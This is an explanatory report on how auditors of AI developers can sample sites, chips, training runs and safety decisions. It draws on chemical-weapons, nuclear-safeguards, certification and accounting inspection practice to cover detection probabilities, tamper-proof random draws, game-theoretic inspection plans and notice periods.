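Making a site's chance of a visit proportional to its size leaves small sites almost exempt, even though 900 chips is more than the amount that triggers the new American export rule on rented computing. The sizes also come from the developer's own register, so if the developer records a site with 9,000 chips as having 900, the chance of a visit drops from 20% to 2%. The auditor can take the sizes from electricity bills or invoices instead, and can set a minimum chance, say 5%, for every site.

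The inclusion probabilities for eight visits compare as follows:

| Design | Site with 55,000 chips | Site with 9,000 chips | Site with 900 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Largest four always, others by lot | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Largest four always, others by size | 100% | 20% | 2% |

### Drawing in stages

An auditor can't check every chip at a site with 5,000 of them, so it samples again within the site, first selecting some racks and then some chips in each of those racks. This saves a lot of work because the auditor needs a list of racks only for the sites it visits.

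The inclusion probabilities at each stage multiply. If a site has a one-in-nine chance of selection, and the inspector picks 10 of its 100 racks and 5 of the 50 chips in each rack, a given chip's chance is 1/9 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 900, so each chip in the sample represents 900 chips.

The weights matter just as much for teams. Suppose the auditor draws 10 of the developer's 60 teams and reads 20 safety decisions from each. A decision has a one-in-six chance of being read if its team made 20 decisions, and a one-in-60 chance if its team made 200. If the auditor averages its findings without weights, each decision by a team that made 20 counts ten times as much as one by a team that made 200.

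Chips at one site tend to be alike because they share managers, suppliers and habits, so an auditor who samples in stages learns less from 200 chips at four sites than from 200 chips drawn from across the company. The usual way to account for this is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of chips checked per site and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than any two chips in the company) to 1 (identical). With 50 chips per site and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 200 chips give about as much information as 34 drawn independently. It is usually better to visit more sites and check fewer chips at each, as far as the travel budget allows.

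### Suspicion and chance

None of these designs uses what the auditor may already suspect. If two of the 40 sites are defective and an engineer's tip narrows them down to a group of five, visiting those five finds both. Five random visits would have only a 24% chance of finding at least one. Inspections are expensive, so an auditor with a good tip should use it.

The case for choosing at random is that auditors' suspicions can be wrong, and a clever violator tries not to arouse them. Auditors usually become suspicious because of complaints, past failures or odd figures. If the developer can guess which signs the auditor looks for, it can put the violation where those signs are absent.

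*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes that inspections under AI treaties follow an anomaly in monitoring data or a request by a member state, along with routine visits to the most important facilities. It does not include random selection, so inspectors would have no reason to visit a small site that raised no alarm. The paper recommends that anomalies trigger inspections automatically because states have often been unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. Selecting sites at random would also avoid the need for an accusation.

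An auditor can inspect both suspect sites and sites chosen at random, but it should report the two sets of results separately. Suppose two of the three suspect sites it visits fail, as does one of the five chosen at random. Pooling these results as three failures in eight visits would probably exaggerate the company's failure rate.

The auditor can produce a combined estimate by treating the suspects as a separate stratum. It has to fix the list of suspects before the draw, visit all of them, and draw the other five sites from the remaining 37. Each of the five then represents 7.4 sites, and the estimated number of failures is 2 + 7.4, or about nine of the 40. If the auditor later adds a visit because of something it found during the audit, it leaves that visit out of the calculation.

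### How inspectors choose chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons, has for years chosen sites to inspect partly on suspicion and partly at random. The sites it inspects include "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's control lists. In 2024, 4,441 of these facilities were open to inspection, and inspectors visited 137 of them, or 3% (OPCW, 2025).

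The treaty requires a random choice among these sites, but the chances need not be equal. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) reports that when the inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country, with equal chances for each, and then a plant within it. A country's only plant was therefore as likely to be inspected as all the plants in another country combined. The OPCW began drawing plants directly in 2008, and since 2012 it has also sorted them by relevance.

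OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the full procedure. Each site gets a score, which is the product of five factors:

- the number of relevant plants at the site, raised to the power of 1.5
- the production volume (3 for a middling volume, otherwise 1)
- the type of product (1, 3 or 7)
- whether any plant makes chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine in them (7 if so, otherwise 1)
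- the time since the last inspection (1 if there was none in the past ten years, and less if there was)

A site with four plants, a medium volume, a product type worth 3, some phosphorus chemistry and no earlier inspection scores 8 × 3 × 3 × 7 × 1 = 504. A small, simple plant can score 1.

The OPCW then divides each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds form pool B and the bottom thirds form pool C. Sites already inspected go into pool D. For 2015, the OPCW reserved 34 of 169 inspections for pool D. Of the rest, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C, a split that the OPCW describes as a balance between targeting and deterrence.

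Within a pool, half of a site's chance of selection depends on geography and half on its score. For the geographic half, a country with *n* sites in the pool gets 1 + √*n*/2 points, which its sites share equally. A country with four sites gets 2 points and one with 400 sites gets 11, so each site in the first country gets about 18 times as many points as each site in the second. For the other half, the OPCW applies the same formula to the sum of the country's site scores and divides the result among the sites in proportion to their scores.

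The pools steer inspectors towards the more relevant sites. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows that, for 2022, sites with scores of 100 or more were 22% of those open to inspection but 40% of the planned inspections. Within a pool, the score made little difference. Low-scoring sites were 14% of pool A but 25% of the sites selected from it. This is probably partly because the square roots favour countries with few sites, whatever those sites produce.

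An auditor could use the same approach for the invented developer's 500 training runs. It might score each run by its computing power, the risks of the resulting model and the time since anyone outside the team examined it, then sort the runs into thirds by score. If it can examine 40 runs, it draws 34 from the riskiest third, 4 from the middle and 2 from the bottom. The inclusion probabilities are about 20%, 2.4% and 1.2%. Every run could be selected, and because the auditor knows these probabilities, it can weight the results to estimate a rate for all 500, though only roughly.

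Some features of the system would be dangerous to copy. The treaty limits the number of inspections of this kind that a country can receive each year to three plus 5% of its sites, up to a maximum of 20. A developer with such a limit would know after its last permitted visit that no more of these inspections could happen until January. The total number of inspections is also a budget decision: the OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections of all kinds for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The chemical plants belong to many separate companies, whereas a single management runs all of an AI developer's sites and can move a violation from one to another.

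### The square-root rule

Companies with many branches often hold one certificate, for instance for quality management, that covers all of them. A rule from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), called MD 1, governs how many sites a certifier must visit. The June 2023 edition sets the minimum for a first audit at the square root of the number of sites, rounded up (IAF, 2023). For the yearly follow-up audits, the certifier multiplies the square root by 0.6 before rounding.

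The certifier must choose at least 25% of the sample at random. It picks the rest so that the sites differ as much as possible, taking into account complaints, earlier audit results, size and location. It must tell the company's head office which sites it has chosen, early enough to allow time to prepare.

The IAF issued a third edition in October 2023, according to ISMS-AC (2023), a Japanese accreditation body. The IAF closed on 1 January 2026 and now refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, so a certifier should check there for the current rule before relying on the June 2023 figures.

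The square root of 40 is 6.3, so under the rule inspectors would visit seven of the invented developer's sites, at least two of them chosen at random. Suppose two of the 40 sites are defective. Even if the auditor chose all seven at random, the probability of missing both would be (33 × 32) / (40 × 39), or 68%, so it would find at least one only about 32% of the time. If the developer can predict the five sites that the auditor picks for variety and keeps them clean, only the two random visits can find a defective site, and the chance of finding one falls to about 10%.

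The rule works less well for larger companies. With 1,600 sites it requires 40 visits, and if two sites were defective, an auditor would have only a 5% chance of finding at least one of them. The rule does not set any particular detection probability, so an auditor who needs one has to calculate the sample size from it, as the next section explains.

The IAF designed the rule for a different purpose, which is to check whether one management system works across a company. Every audit includes the head office, which runs that system, and a bad system will probably cause problems at most branches. MD 1 allows sampling only where sites do very similar work, as the branches of a bank do. Where sites differ significantly, the certifier must visit all of them in the first audit and 30% of them in each yearly follow-up. A training cluster, a hall of chips that serve customers and a research office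 have little in common, so a strict reading of MD 1 might require visits to all 40 sites at first and 12 in each follow-up year.

One of its provisions would be worth adopting for AI audits. If a single site has a major failure, the whole company must wait for its certificate until it fixes the problem, and it cannot avoid the delay by dropping that site from the certificate.

### How American regulators choose audits to review

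The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies on the American stock market. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least every three years. At each firm, inspectors select some completed audits and review parts of each. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, so how the PCAOB selects cases could become directly relevant.

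PCAOB inspectors generally use both risk-based and random selection, and the inspected firm cannot limit or influence their choice (*2026 Inspection Procedures*). Most selections are based on the board's own view of where the risk of a serious misstatement is higher (*Basics of Inspections*).

The board adopted more random selection partly to keep firms from anticipating its choices. Jeanette Franzel, then a board member, said that some randomness might improve audits for this reason, although CFO noted that there was no evidence that firms could predict the selections. According to MACPA's *PCAOB contemplates more random inspections*, she also thought that selections outside the risk-based approach could help the board assess compliance. James Doty, then chairman, asked whether randomness would allow "better inferences about how pervasive audit deficiencies may be" (Whitehouse, 2015).

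If auditors choose some sites, models and teams at random and others by risk, they can estimate how common a problem is across the developer only from the random part. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) cautions that, because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) mixes the two methods, its results do not come from a representative sample of a firm's audits. The PCAOB does not intend its reports as a "balanced report card" either. If inspectors find serious faults in 30% of the audits they review at one firm and 15% at another, the difference may be due to how they chose which audits to review.

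Selection also happens within each audit, because inspectors generally concentrate on the parts that are complex, important or often done badly. Even an audit chosen at random can therefore make the firm's ordinary work look worse than it is. An AI auditor who chose ten teams at random but read only their most worrying decisions would have the same problem. To estimate how common bad decisions are, the auditor has to choose the decisions at random too.

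### A draw that both sides can trust

A developer may suspect the auditor of deliberately choosing its weakest site, and the auditor may suspect the developer of interfering with the draw. Both need a selection procedure that neither can manipulate.

At the OPCW, staff first check the data, run several trial selections and correct any errors. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection, as Gulay and Forman describe. Freezing the data first is essential, because anyone who could edit the list after seeing the result could remove a site they didn't want inspected. But member states still have to trust the OPCW to run the program honestly and only once. A private auditor can't expect that much trust, but it can avoid needing it with a little more work.

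The two sides sign a file containing a numbered list of sites, the number of visits and the program that will draw the sites. They also record the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. They should do this shortly before the draw, because a site that opens after they sign can't be selected.

Next, the auditor and developer need a random number that neither of them controls. They can agree to use the winning numbers of a national lottery on a future date, or they can each choose a number secretly and add the two. If the sites are numbered from 0 to 39, the auditor might choose 23 and the developer 31. The sum is 54, and subtracting 40 gives site 14. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random and neither knew the other's number.

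The two sides exchange fingerprints of their secret numbers before revealing them, to prove that neither waited to see the other's choice. The numbers must be very long, because if there were only 40 possibilities, the developer could try each one until it matched the auditor's fingerprint. Whoever reveals last can work out the result and then refuse to continue, so the contract should treat refusing to continue as a refusal of access.

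The program uses the random number to select sites from the list. The same number and list always give the same selection, so either side can repeat the calculation to check it. The contract should say that the first draw is final. If the developer could demand one new draw whenever it disliked the result, a single defective site's chance of a visit would fall from 20% to 4%, because the site would have to be drawn twice in a row.

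The developer can also run the program with the lottery number, and will know at once which sites to clean up. The auditor can prevent this by choosing a secret number and giving the developer the number's fingerprint before the lottery. The program combines the secret number with the lottery result, so only the auditor knows which sites it selected. After the visits, the auditor reveals the secret number, and the developer can confirm that the auditor did not steer the choice.

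Finally, the developer must not be able to substitute one site for another. With eight random visits and two defective sites among the 40, the auditor has a 36% chance of finding at least one. If the developer may swap a single site, perhaps by citing maintenance, it can remove a defective one from the sample. The auditor then succeeds only if it drew both, and the chance falls to 3.6%. Some sites may really be inaccessible, for example after a fire, so the program should put all 40 sites in random order at the start and use the ninth as the replacement. The report should still list the original site as selected but not inspected.

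## Working out how many to inspect

The sample size depends on how many units are on the list, the smallest number of defective units that would be serious, and the chance of missing them all that the auditor will accept. The share of the list inspected matters little. For example, about 300 checks can be enough for 400,000 chips, while 40 sites may need 27 visits.

### The chance of missing every defective site

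Suppose two of the invented developer's 40 sites are defective and the auditor visits ten at random. The chance that the first defective site is among the 30 unvisited ones is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the other 39 sites are unvisited, so the chance that the second is among them is 29/39. Multiplying the two gives a 56% chance of missing both, so the detection probability is 44%, provided the auditor recognises a defect on seeing it.

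If *d* of *N* units are defective and the auditor draws *n* at random, the chance of missing all of them is

(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

with one factor for each defective unit. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. For 40 sites it gives the following detection probabilities:

| Sites visited | 1 defective | 2 defective | 4 defective |
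|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 27 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 36 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Finding *n* from this formula takes trial and error. The IAEA (2022) gives a simpler one in its safeguards glossary:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)), rounded up

where β is the accepted chance of missing every defective unit. The shortcut treats each factor in the product as equal to the first, which is 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance of missing all *d* units is then (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*, and setting that equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

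With two defective sites and a β of 10%, the shortcut gives 40 × (1 − √0.1) = 27.4, or 28 visits, one more than necessary. It overestimates because the later factors are slightly smaller than the first (29/39 is less than 30/40). Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method saves at most three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. That saving hardly matters for records but might for trips to data centres, and a spreadsheet can do the exact calculation.

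### How few defective units would matter

The auditor doesn't know how many units are defective, so it has to choose the smallest number it wants to be reasonably sure of catching and use that as *d*.

The IAEA bases the number of containers to inspect on the amount of nuclear material whose loss would matter. For plutonium this "significant quantity" is 8 kg, roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. Dividing it by the amount in each container gives the number of containers a thief would have to empty. An IAEA inspection manual (1982) gives the example of a store of 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. Since 8/0.375 is 21.3, a thief would have to empty 22 containers, and the manual calculates a sample of 48 for a 5% chance of missing the theft.

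Someone must also choose what chance of missing a problem is acceptable. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. The standard safeguards agreement did not define these quantities. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts considered the problem for several years before proposing figures in 1977. Someone has to make the same decisions for audits of AI developers.

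For a limit on training, computing power can take the place of plutonium. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, points out that a run of *H* operations lasting *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, where *a* is the number of operations that one chip performs in a day. This minimum can serve as *d*. If the invented developer's chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and a forbidden run takes 90 days, the numbers are:

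| Size of forbidden run (operations) | Chips needed | Share of the 400,000 | Chips to check for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.8% | 372 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8% | 36 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 80% | 2 |

A developer could use fewer chips by training more slowly. Spread over a year, the smallest of these runs needs only about 800 chips, and the auditor has to check about 1,500 to find one of them. But an auditor who checks 372 chips every quarter already makes about 1,500 checks a year. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that slower training therefore raises the chance of evasion by less than 5%.

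All of this assumes that an inspector can tell from a chip what it was doing weeks earlier. The proposal relies on chips that occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, which would require firmware changes. It estimates that, with such chips, about 232 inspectors making 232,000 checks a year could catch a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Baker also estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about the same as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

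Other claims need a different *d*. An auditor checking for missing chips might set *d* at 750, the number at which the new American export rule takes effect. Finding at least one of 750 missing chips among 400,000 with 95% probability takes about 1,600 checks. If a single reckless release would matter, *d* is 1 and the detection probability is *n*/*N*. The auditor would have to read 475 of 500 decisions to have a 95% chance of including the bad one, so it makes more sense to read them all or to start with the riskiest.

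### Few sites, many records

Sampling works much better on long lists. If 25 of the developer's 500 training runs broke a rule, an auditor who examines 56 runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that did (the IAEA's shortcut gives 57). If 1% of the 400,000 chips on the register are missing, checking 299 gives the same chance of finding at least one missing chip.

When the list is far longer than the sample, drawing a few hundred units hardly changes the proportion of defective ones among the rest. The chance that a sample of *n* units includes no defective ones is then close to (1 − *v*)^*n*, where *v* is the defective share, whatever the length of the list. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service uses this formula for violations in food. For 95% detection, its table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* lists 300 samples for a violation rate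 of 1% and 2,995, about ten times as many, for a rate of 0.1%.

The exact figures for a defective share of 5% come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, calculated them for checks on nuclear material:

| Units on the list | Sample for 95% detection | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 100% |
| 40 | 31 | 78% |
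| 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 500 | 56 | 11% |
| 15,000 | 59 | 0.4% |
| 10 million | 59 | 0.0006% |

Auditors therefore need to inspect every site if a developer has 19 or fewer, and 31 sites if it has 40. Most auditors lack the resources for 31 site visits, but they can combine a quick check of every site with a thorough check of some. Los Alamos does this with its nuclear material. Outside one vault, staff confirm that every item is present and that any seal on it is intact, but they measure the contents of only a random sample of unsealed items, because measuring is slower. An AI auditor could compare the electricity use and chip purchases of all 40 sites with what the developer declared, and then send inspectors to ten.

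An auditor can also sample parts of a training run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into short segments, saves the state of the model at the start and end of each, and has a verifier repeat a few segments chosen at random. If the trainer made up a share *s* of the segments, it passes *k* checks with a probability of at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. If a tenth of the run is made up, 29 checks give a 95% chance of detection. The measured detection rates roughly matched the formula, but the models tested had at most 500,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

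*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to companies that pay a provider to adapt a model for them. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of the computation, a customer who checks ten blocks has a 65% chance of catching it. In both schemes, the trainer must commit to its records before it learns which parts the verifier will check.

### Inspectors who miss what is in front of them

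The calculations so far assume that an inspector who visits a defective site always recognises the problem. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective, and the detection probability depends on both.

Suppose inspectors recognise a defective site only 60% of the time. With 27 visits to 40 sites, two of them defective, the auditor has a 10% chance of visiting neither defective site, a 45% chance of visiting one and a 45% chance of visiting both. The probability of detecting neither is 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.4² = 35%, so the detection probability is 65% instead of 90%. Even visiting all 40 sites would raise it only to 84%.

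Making each visit more thorough can raise detection as much as adding visits. If inspectors spent longer at each site and recognised 90% of defects, 18 visits would also give 65% detection. An auditor can measure its recognition rate by planting known faults, with the developer's consent, and recording what share its inspectors find.

SciCheck shows how low the detection rate can be when someone is trying to deceive. Part of the system looks for anomalies in the statistics that a trainer reports for each training step. Fabricated runs that replayed statistics from genuine training appeared no more anomalous than honest runs on any of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried. Checking more of the same statistics would not have helped, but repeating parts of the computation did.

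A developer can also choose how conspicuous to make its violations. A thief of nuclear material can empty a few containers, which inspectors will probably notice if they pick one, or take a little from many, which makes each theft harder to measure. IAEA staff therefore calculate the detection probability for a range of such strategies and report the lowest result. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* extends this method to thieves who also combine material from several kinds of container. In its hypothetical enrichment plant, with 1,800 cylinders and 137 measurements, the thief's best combination had only an 11% chance of being detected.

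An AI developer could run a forbidden job on 3,200 chips full time or on 32,000 chips for a tenth of the time. An auditor who looks for chips that train around the clock would miss the second arrangement. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a random hour along with each random chip and checking what the chip was doing then. The second arrangement uses ten times as many chips, but each is a tenth as likely to be running the job in the chosen hour, so the chance of catching it is the same.

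### Records that resemble each other

The divisor introduced earlier for chips at one site also applies to decisions made by one team. If an auditor reads 20 safety decisions from each of ten teams and the correlation within teams is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 decisions then give about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as 42 independent ones would.

The chance of detecting failures depends on how they are spread across teams. Suppose that three of the developer's 60 teams skip every safety review, the others skip none, and all teams make the same number of decisions. One decision in 20 is then defective, and a sample of 200 decisions drawn from the whole company would almost certainly include one. But an auditor who first draws ten teams has a 57% chance of missing all three that skip reviews, and reading more records from those ten wouldn't help. Reading one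 decision from each of the 60 teams would be certain to find the problem.

Pests can gather in one part of a shipment, and the international standard for plant inspectors, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, includes a separate method for this case. An AI auditor who suspects that failures cluster in certain teams should add more teams to the sample before adding more records per team.

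### A developer that knows the plan

The formulas give the right probabilities for any fixed set of defective sites as long as the auditor draws sites at random. But a developer can study the auditor's habits and then choose where to put a violation. Auditors can plan for this using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else will do.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a simple inspection game in which one player decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break a rule. The second player gains by breaking the rule if there are no inspections. Constant inspection makes that player comply, but then the inspector no longer has a reason to inspect. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both players choose at random and some violations occur.

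An inspector can do better by committing to a plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over a series of periods. If the inspector can commit to the right random plan, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain. The file that both sides sign before the draw can create this commitment, but the developer must not find out when the auditor has used up its visits.

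Now suppose the developer can hide one violation at any of its 40 sites, and the auditor visits ten. The sites' inclusion probabilities average 25%, so unless they are all equal, at least one is below 25%. A developer that knows these probabilities will use the site with the lowest. The auditor therefore does best by giving every site the same 25% chance, provided the sites are equally useful to the developer and equally easy to inspect. The developer does best by also choosing its site at random, because an auditor who discovered any preference could exploit it.

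The answer changes when sites differ in size. Suppose the developer wants to hide as much computing power as possible and gets nothing if caught. Its four large sites have 55,000 chips each, and the other 36 have 5,000 each. If every site had the same 25% chance of a visit, the developer would use a large site and could expect to hide 75% of 55,000 chips, or about 41,000. The auditor should raise the chances at the large sites until the developer no longer prefers them, which takes a 92.5% chance of a visit at each large site and 17.5% at each small one. This still adds up to ten visits, and the developer can then expect to hide about 4,100 chips whichever site it uses. Visiting all four large sites every time and drawing six of the others at random gives almost the same result and is easier to explain.

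In this game the auditor would never visit a site with fewer than about 4,100 chips, because the developer would gain less from certain success there than from a gamble elsewhere. Skipping these sites is unsafe if the developer can link several of them for one training run, so each still needs some chance of a visit.

Violations may also be easier to recognise at some sites than at others. Suppose inspectors recognise 90% of violations at half of the 40 sites but only 45% at the other half, where equipment is harder to reach. If every site is equally likely to be visited, the developer would use a difficult site and face a detection probability of about 11%. If the auditor visits each difficult site twice as often as each easy one, the probability is 15% everywhere. An auditor should therefore go more often to sites where violations are harder to recognise. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific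 Detection Capabilities* (2024) covers the harder case where the effects of several detectors do not simply add up. The inspector then has to randomise over whole combinations of locations, because a separate probability for each location does not fully describe a plan.

Splitting a violation between groups of units does not necessarily help the developer avoid detection. The IAEA's 1982 manual tested this for a uranium fuel plant with seven groups of items. It set each group's sample size as if a thief would take the entire 1,500 kg from that group. In three examples where the thief took material from several groups, the chance of missing the theft was between 4.3% and 4.9%, just under the planned 5%. The manual also calculated sample sizes using a game in which the thief chooses the best strategy. For the two largest groups, this gave 479 and 477 items, close to the 470 and 475 given by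 the ordinary formula. This agreement depends on inspectors recognising every defective item they pick.

### How much detection is enough to deter

An auditor that wants to prevent violations may need a smaller sample than one that wants to be confident of finding them. If a developer cares only about money, gains *G* from a violation and loses *L* when caught, it will comply when the detection probability is above *G*/*L*. For the company described earlier, with $10 million to gain and $50 million to lose, the threshold is 20%. If it also has to give up the gain when caught, the threshold falls to *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 17%.

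Ten random visits to 40 sites give a 25% chance of finding a single bad one, which is enough to deter this company. If inspectors recognise only 60% of violations, the chance is 15% and the company will cheat. The auditor then needs 14 visits to bring the chance back above 20%.

No sample can deter a developer whose gain is larger than its penalty. If being first with a new model is worth $1 billion and the penalty is $50 million, the developer profits even if it is certain to be caught. If the probability of detection is 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it.

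Sites with different gains from a violation have different thresholds. Suppose a violation is worth $40 million at each of the four large sites and $5 million at each of the 36 small ones, and the penalty is again $50 million. The large sites need a chance of detection just above 80% and the small ones just above 10%. If inspectors recognize every violation at the sites they visit, that takes about 4 × 0.8 + 36 × 0.1 = 6.8 visits on average. An auditor with ten visits can use the remaining three or so at the sites it finds most suspicious. Drawing all ten with equal chances would give every site a 25% chance of a visit, which is more than the small sites need but far too little for the large ones.

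The set of plans good enough to deter cheating is called the "cone of deterrence", a term that *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) credits to the game theorist Kilgour. Its own models are about when to inspect, but they lead to a similar condition, in which compliance depends only on the ratio between the gain and the penalty. It also shows that in many of these games the inspector can use the same random plan whether or not the penalty is high enough, relative to the gain, to deter cheating. This is useful because outsiders can rarely do more than guess what a company would gain by cheating.

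### The same sites year after year

An audit that repeats every year has several chances to find a lasting violation. If one of the 40 sites is defective and the auditor draws ten afresh each year, the chance of missing that site three years in a row is 0.75³, or 42%. The chance of finding it at least once reaches 90% after about eight years.

The auditor could speed this up by not returning to any site until it has visited them all. It would then have only a 25% chance of missing a violation for three years if the violation stayed at one site, and would be certain to reach that site by the fourth. But the developer would know that a site visited in the first year would not be visited again until the fifth. If it then moved the violation there, it would have a 75% chance of escaping detection for all three years, since only the first year's draw could catch it. The developer gains nothing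 by moving the violation if the auditor makes a fresh draw each year.

As a compromise, the auditor can favour sites it has not yet visited without exempting the others. In the second year it could draw eight of the 30 unvisited sites and two of the ten already visited, giving each unvisited site a 27% chance of inspection and each visited site a 20% chance.

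## Deciding when to arrive and how much warning to give

An auditor learns little from even a well-drawn sample if the developer has time to tidy up the chosen sites before the auditor arrives. The notice period runs from when the developer learns what the auditor will inspect until the auditor has access to it. This period must be shorter than the time the developer needs to hide or repair what the auditor is checking.

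An auditor who arrives at the gate unannounced but waits three hours to enter the server room has in effect given three hours' notice. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) warns that a nuclear plant's operator can use any gap between notice and entry to remove, shut down or disguise undeclared work, or to cause further delay.

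### Which traces outlast a warning

At an AI developer, hiding something can take anywhere from seconds to days, and some records are out of the developer's reach altogether.

| What the auditor checks | Time needed to hide or change it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A job running on the chips | Seconds | Job log, saved weights, a drop in power use |
| A safety setting or an access permission | Minutes | Change history |
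| A missing safety review | Hours, by writing one and backdating it | File history, emails, what staff remember |
| Racks of chips | Days | Shipping papers, entry-badge records, empty floor space |
| Last month's electricity use | Impossible if the utility holds the readings | The readings |

An auditor can give a month's notice when requesting the utility's readings without weakening the check, and a day's notice is probably acceptable for counting racks. Even ten minutes' notice is too much for inspecting a running job, so the auditor has to arrive unannounced or rely on what the job leaves behind. A job log is useful only if the developer can't edit it, since two hours' notice is enough time to delete a few lines.

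The auditor can also start collecting evidence the moment it gives notice. Curtis and colleagues describe monitoring equipment that the operator switches on when the inspectors announce themselves, and that records its start time. An AI audit contract could require the developer to stop deleting files as soon as it receives notice, and to send a list of every job then running. If a site's power use falls by a third in the next ten minutes, the auditor can ask which jobs stopped.

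### Secret dates and secret targets

The nuclear inspectorate's guide for governments, IAEA (2014), describes inspections with different amounts of warning. For a scheduled inspection, the agency usually gives a week's notice. For a short-notice inspection, it typically gives less than 48 or 24 hours, depending on what was agreed beforehand. For an unannounced inspection, the inspectors may hand over the notification at the gate.

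An operator can also know when inspectors will visit but not what they will ask to see. In one case in the guide, inspectors were at a research reactor for a visit the operator expected. On the second day, they handed over a letter asking to see the waste treatment and storage buildings two hours later.

An AI auditor could do the same by arriving on the first Monday of every quarter and naming the site or team that morning. To be safe, the invented developer would have to prepare all 40 sites and 60 teams, which is a lot of work if hundreds of safety reviews are missing. However, this schedule would do little to catch a forbidden training run, because the developer can stop the run everywhere with one command. It would lose about 1% of its computing time by pausing the run for four days a year. The auditor therefore has to keep the date secret too when checking for anything so easy to stop.

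### Two hours' notice at nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have used surprise visits since the 1980s. A centrifuge enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most such plants make low-enriched uranium for power stations, but an operator could rearrange the pipework to make highly enriched uranium for bombs. In March 1983, the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and the countries with centrifuge technology agreed on an approach called limited-frequency unannounced access. Operators would let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request, which could come during a routine inspection or at a random time.

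They expected 4 to 12 such visits a year at plants up to a certain size. The number depended partly on how long an operator would need to convert the plant and make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, according to Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*.

Whether a notice period is short enough depends on the violation. Rebuilding a hall takes much longer than two hours. But an operator can also cheat by connecting cylinders of undeclared uranium to the existing pipes to make extra low-enriched uranium, and it might disconnect the cylinders before the inspectors get in. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, therefore proposed cameras at the connection points, which the IAEA could switch on as the inspection began.

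The IAEA next tried short notice at fuel factories, where it wanted to verify all the uranium going in and out. An inspector who comes on fixed dates sees only what is there on those dates. At a General Electric plant in the United States in 1989–90, inspectors came at random times with two hours' notice, and the plant had to keep each item for a fixed time so that every item had some chance of being checked. The inspectors could not measure finished fuel assemblies, so they measured the rods and followed them into the assemblies as far as they could.

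The trial's report concluded that the agency had been "unable to reach its goal to verify 100% of the flows". Sanborn and Lu think one reason was the lack of advance declarations. Without such declarations, a dishonest plant could wait to see whether inspectors came, then give true figures for the items they could measure and falsify the rest.

### Declaring first and checking later

An advance declaration removes that option. The operator commits to a record of each item before knowing whether anyone will check the item, and cannot change the record afterwards. It must then keep the item available for an agreed period, called the residence time. An auditor who arrives during that period can compare the item with the record.

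Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, give three conditions under which a sample taken this way supports a conclusion about everything that passed through the plant:

- every item must be available for selection at some possible inspection date
- the operator must declare each item's contents before it knows which items the inspectors will check
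- the operator must not alter an item between its selection and the check

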